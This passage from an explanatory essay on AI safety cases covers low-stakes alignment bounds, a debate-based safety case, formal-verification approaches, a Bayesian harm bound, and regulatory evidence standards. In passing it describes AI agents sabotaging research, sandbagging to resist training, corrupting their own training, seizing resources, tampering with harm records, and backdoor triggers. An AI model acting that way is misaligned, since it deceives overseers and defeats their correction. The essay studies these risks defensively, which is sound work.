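The average error rate is enough in this example because no single reply can do much harm. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and k the number that pass before the developer can retrain the system on the results. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, to

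order ρ × k × √T

The loss per decision then shrinks over time, even if the questions change, because the system keeps learning from the new ones.

If no reply can cost the broadband company more than £50, the 3.65 million replies it sends a year could cost it at most £183 million. With the unknown constant set to 1, the bound on its yearly loss is £9.6 million if it retrains after every 100 replies, and £955 million if it retrains once a day, which is more than it could possibly lose. These bounds are much weaker than the limit of about £230,000 a year in the safety case above because they don't assume that future questions will resemble the old ones.

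Christiano's argument also needs a perfect objective. If the reward model misjudges the value of each reply by up to £1, the system can choose replies that are £2 worse than the best ones. This adds up to £7.3 million a year, and retraining on the same reward model never removes it. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting partly because it isolates the problem of finding a good objective. The proof also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so he offers an informal argument for them.

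Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply these ideas to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. During training, two AI systems debate an answer, and the system earns reward according to human judgements of the debate. One copy of the agent then works in an offline data centre, which the company resets after each job. The safety case has four claims:

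1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below ε during deployment.
4. An error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

Theory is meant to support the second claim, but it can do so only if human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. As with the confident-sounding responses that mislead voters, collecting more judgements of the same kind would not show whether they do. The first claim requires evidence that the agent isn't avoiding good moves to stop training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get this evidence, and they do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument of this kind.

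Low stakes do not rule out serious harm. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate over thousands of small steps that people don't understand. For a setting to count as low stakes, he also requires that AI systems be unable to quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources, because the developer could not correct systems that did either.

Now suppose that a single reply could cause an irreversible disaster. To keep the chance of a disaster across a year's 3.65 million replies below 1%, the error rate must be below about one in 360 million. Random tests would need about 1.1 billion labels, with no errors found, to show this. Even then, they would not cover a failure that occurs only in situations absent from the tests, so the developer needs a limit on the risk of every decision.

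*Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's posts, describes one way to train for this. An adversary looks for inputs that make the system behave badly, and it gets credit for describing such an input even if it can't produce one. For instance, a program might cause a catastrophe only when it sees the solution to a puzzle that nobody can solve. The adversary can point to that rule in the program without solving the puzzle. The notes also describe a fast detector that flags catastrophic actions and may raise a few false alarms.

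### Proofs about a model of the world

A limit on the risk of every decision requires predictions about situations that nobody has tested. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to get them from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
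- A verifier produces a proof, or a proved limit on probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues start their case from the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. And a self-driving car's record of a million miles without trouble may stop being relevant once other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

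"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. At the lowest level there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Higher levels include causal models that experts have fully audited and models verified against the laws of physics. The paper ranks specifications similarly. Human judges who rely on intuition are near the bottom, and preference data belong there too.

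The obvious objection is that nobody can prove the world model or the specification correct. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the first problem. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a policy with a perfect proof is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1 in 10,000, this is 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000.

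Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* illustrates the gap with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they had no proof about the landing itself. Historically, about half of Mars missions failed, and software accounted for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only to about 40%. Dickson is even less hopeful about biology. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, but he thinks predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years.

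*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model doesn't have to be precise as long as the truth lies within its bounds. To rule out infection by a virus, one could check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body. This answers the demand for precision well, but somebody still has to show that the check covers every route to harm. Dickson mentions one route it may miss, which is using gene editing to insert a sequence directly into human cells.

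The reply also relies on monitoring software, which compares what happens with the world model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. The verifier then needs to prove only that the backup can still recover, which is easier than proving that the advanced system is always safe. This works for a power grid with a safe fallback, but not if the first visible deviation is already a disaster.

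The reply also argues that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it helps anyone reviewing a safety case. But the reply concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. The approach therefore offers little help with the systems for which developers most often train reward models.

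*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that software can formally analyse, and cites work on learning them with measurable error. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, cautions that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, since mistakes in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that if "safe" means never making a false claim, a system that people trust to be safe must fail at some tasks that a person can easily and provably solve. No world model can remove this limit, but the proof depends on that strict definition, and a system that declines a few such tasks could still be very useful.

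Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas described here. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that the agency cancelled plans to develop specialised AI for the work because general AI systems were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme now builds tools for verification, starting with cybersecurity. His successor, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. She also expects that, as AI systems produce more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Making proofs easier to produce therefore doesn't answer the critics' main objection,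 although it gives people more time to work on it.

### A Bayesian limit on the chance of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single world model with many candidate theories. Each theory has a prior probability and predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm.

The average of the theories' harm probabilities can be too low if the correct theory has little weight. The highest harm probability over all theories would be safe, but some far-fetched theory would object to almost any action. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest value over the theories that are still plausible. They rank the theories by posterior probability, and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Here is an example with α = 0.02:

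| Theory | Posterior probability | Combined with those above | Chance of harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 2 | 25% | 95% | 0.2% | Yes |
| 3 | 4% | 99% | 30% | Yes |
| 4 | 1% | 100% | 90% | No |

The average chance of harm is 2.2%, but the highest estimate among the plausible theories is 30%. A system that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would allow this action if it used the average and block it if it used the highest estimate.

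By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those kept. As long as it is, the true chance of harm from any action at any time is no higher than the highest chance under any kept theory. This holds even if the data aren't independent and the system influences which data it sees.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. If the data come from that theory, this reciprocal does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never reaches that level, the theory's posterior probability stays above δ times its prior, and so above α, which keeps the theory on the list.

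The central assumption is that the true theory has a positive prior probability, and the right choice of α depends on how large that probability is. In the example, α = 0.02 gives a guarantee at δ = 5% only if the true theory's prior was above 40%. If the prior was one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005, so Theory 4 stays on the list and the limit rises to 90%. If the true theory was never on the list, the theorem guarantees nothing. With independent data, the posterior then settles on the theories closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. These can badly underestimate the harm, just as the best-fitting straight line can be wrong about the middle of a curve.

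The theorem also requires a list of separate theories, so it doesn't directly cover a linear reward model with a continuous prior, which gives every exact set of weights zero probability. A developer could instead allow ten values for each of 4,096 weights and assume that one of the 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations is correct. If all combinations are equally likely at first, it takes nearly 100,000 comparisons to drop a theory that predicts a 71% preference where the true rate is 50%. Collecting that much data is realistic, but no computer could go through the list. The limit does remain conservative about untested responses, because theories that differ only on those responses all stay on the list.

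Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated problem with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely theories. An action caused an "explosion", which ended the episode, if its reward was too high. A guarantee at δ = 5% requires α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, explosions were rare, but the system blocked nearly every action and earned little. When α was close to 1, it earned more but often caused explosions. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories, so the test gives no clear practical reason to prefer the cautious rule.

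It also shows why limiting the risk of each decision may not be enough. Even a safeguard that used the true theory failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action. An episode had up to 25 actions, and 25 independent risks of 10% give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Another difficulty is that a theory that predicts when harm occurs fits the data as well as one that predicts when somebody records harm, as long as the records are accurate. Both theories then stay on the list if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can avoid tampering from the start. The same reasoning could protect against misleading votes if the developer includes a theory in which people are wrong.

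In practice a neural network would have to estimate the harm probabilities, and the system choosing the actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues list this among the open problems. It is the same kind of problem as over-optimisation of a reward model.

### What officials accept as evidence

Safety cases are becoming part of policy faster than numerical standards for them are. AISI notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases, or something similar, in their plans for highly capable models. AISI has also published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse, in which a hypothetical developer has testers attack the safeguards and then uses the results to estimate real-world risk. Going from test results to a risk estimate is the step from claim 2 to claim 6 in the broadband example.

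Claim 7 is harder because it needs an agreed limit. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reports that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The gaps it lists include definitions of acceptable harm, risk thresholds, safety evidence before release and independent verification of developers' claims. Without a threshold, a reviewer can check that an error rate is below 0.1%, but not whether 0.1% is low enough.

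Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

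A statistical guarantee depends on when the developer stops testing. A developer whose system fails can make a minor change and retest with new questions until the system passes by luck, just as one of 20 equally flawed reward models may show no errors. A regulator who sees only the successful test would still read it as 95% confidence, so the safety case should report every attempt.
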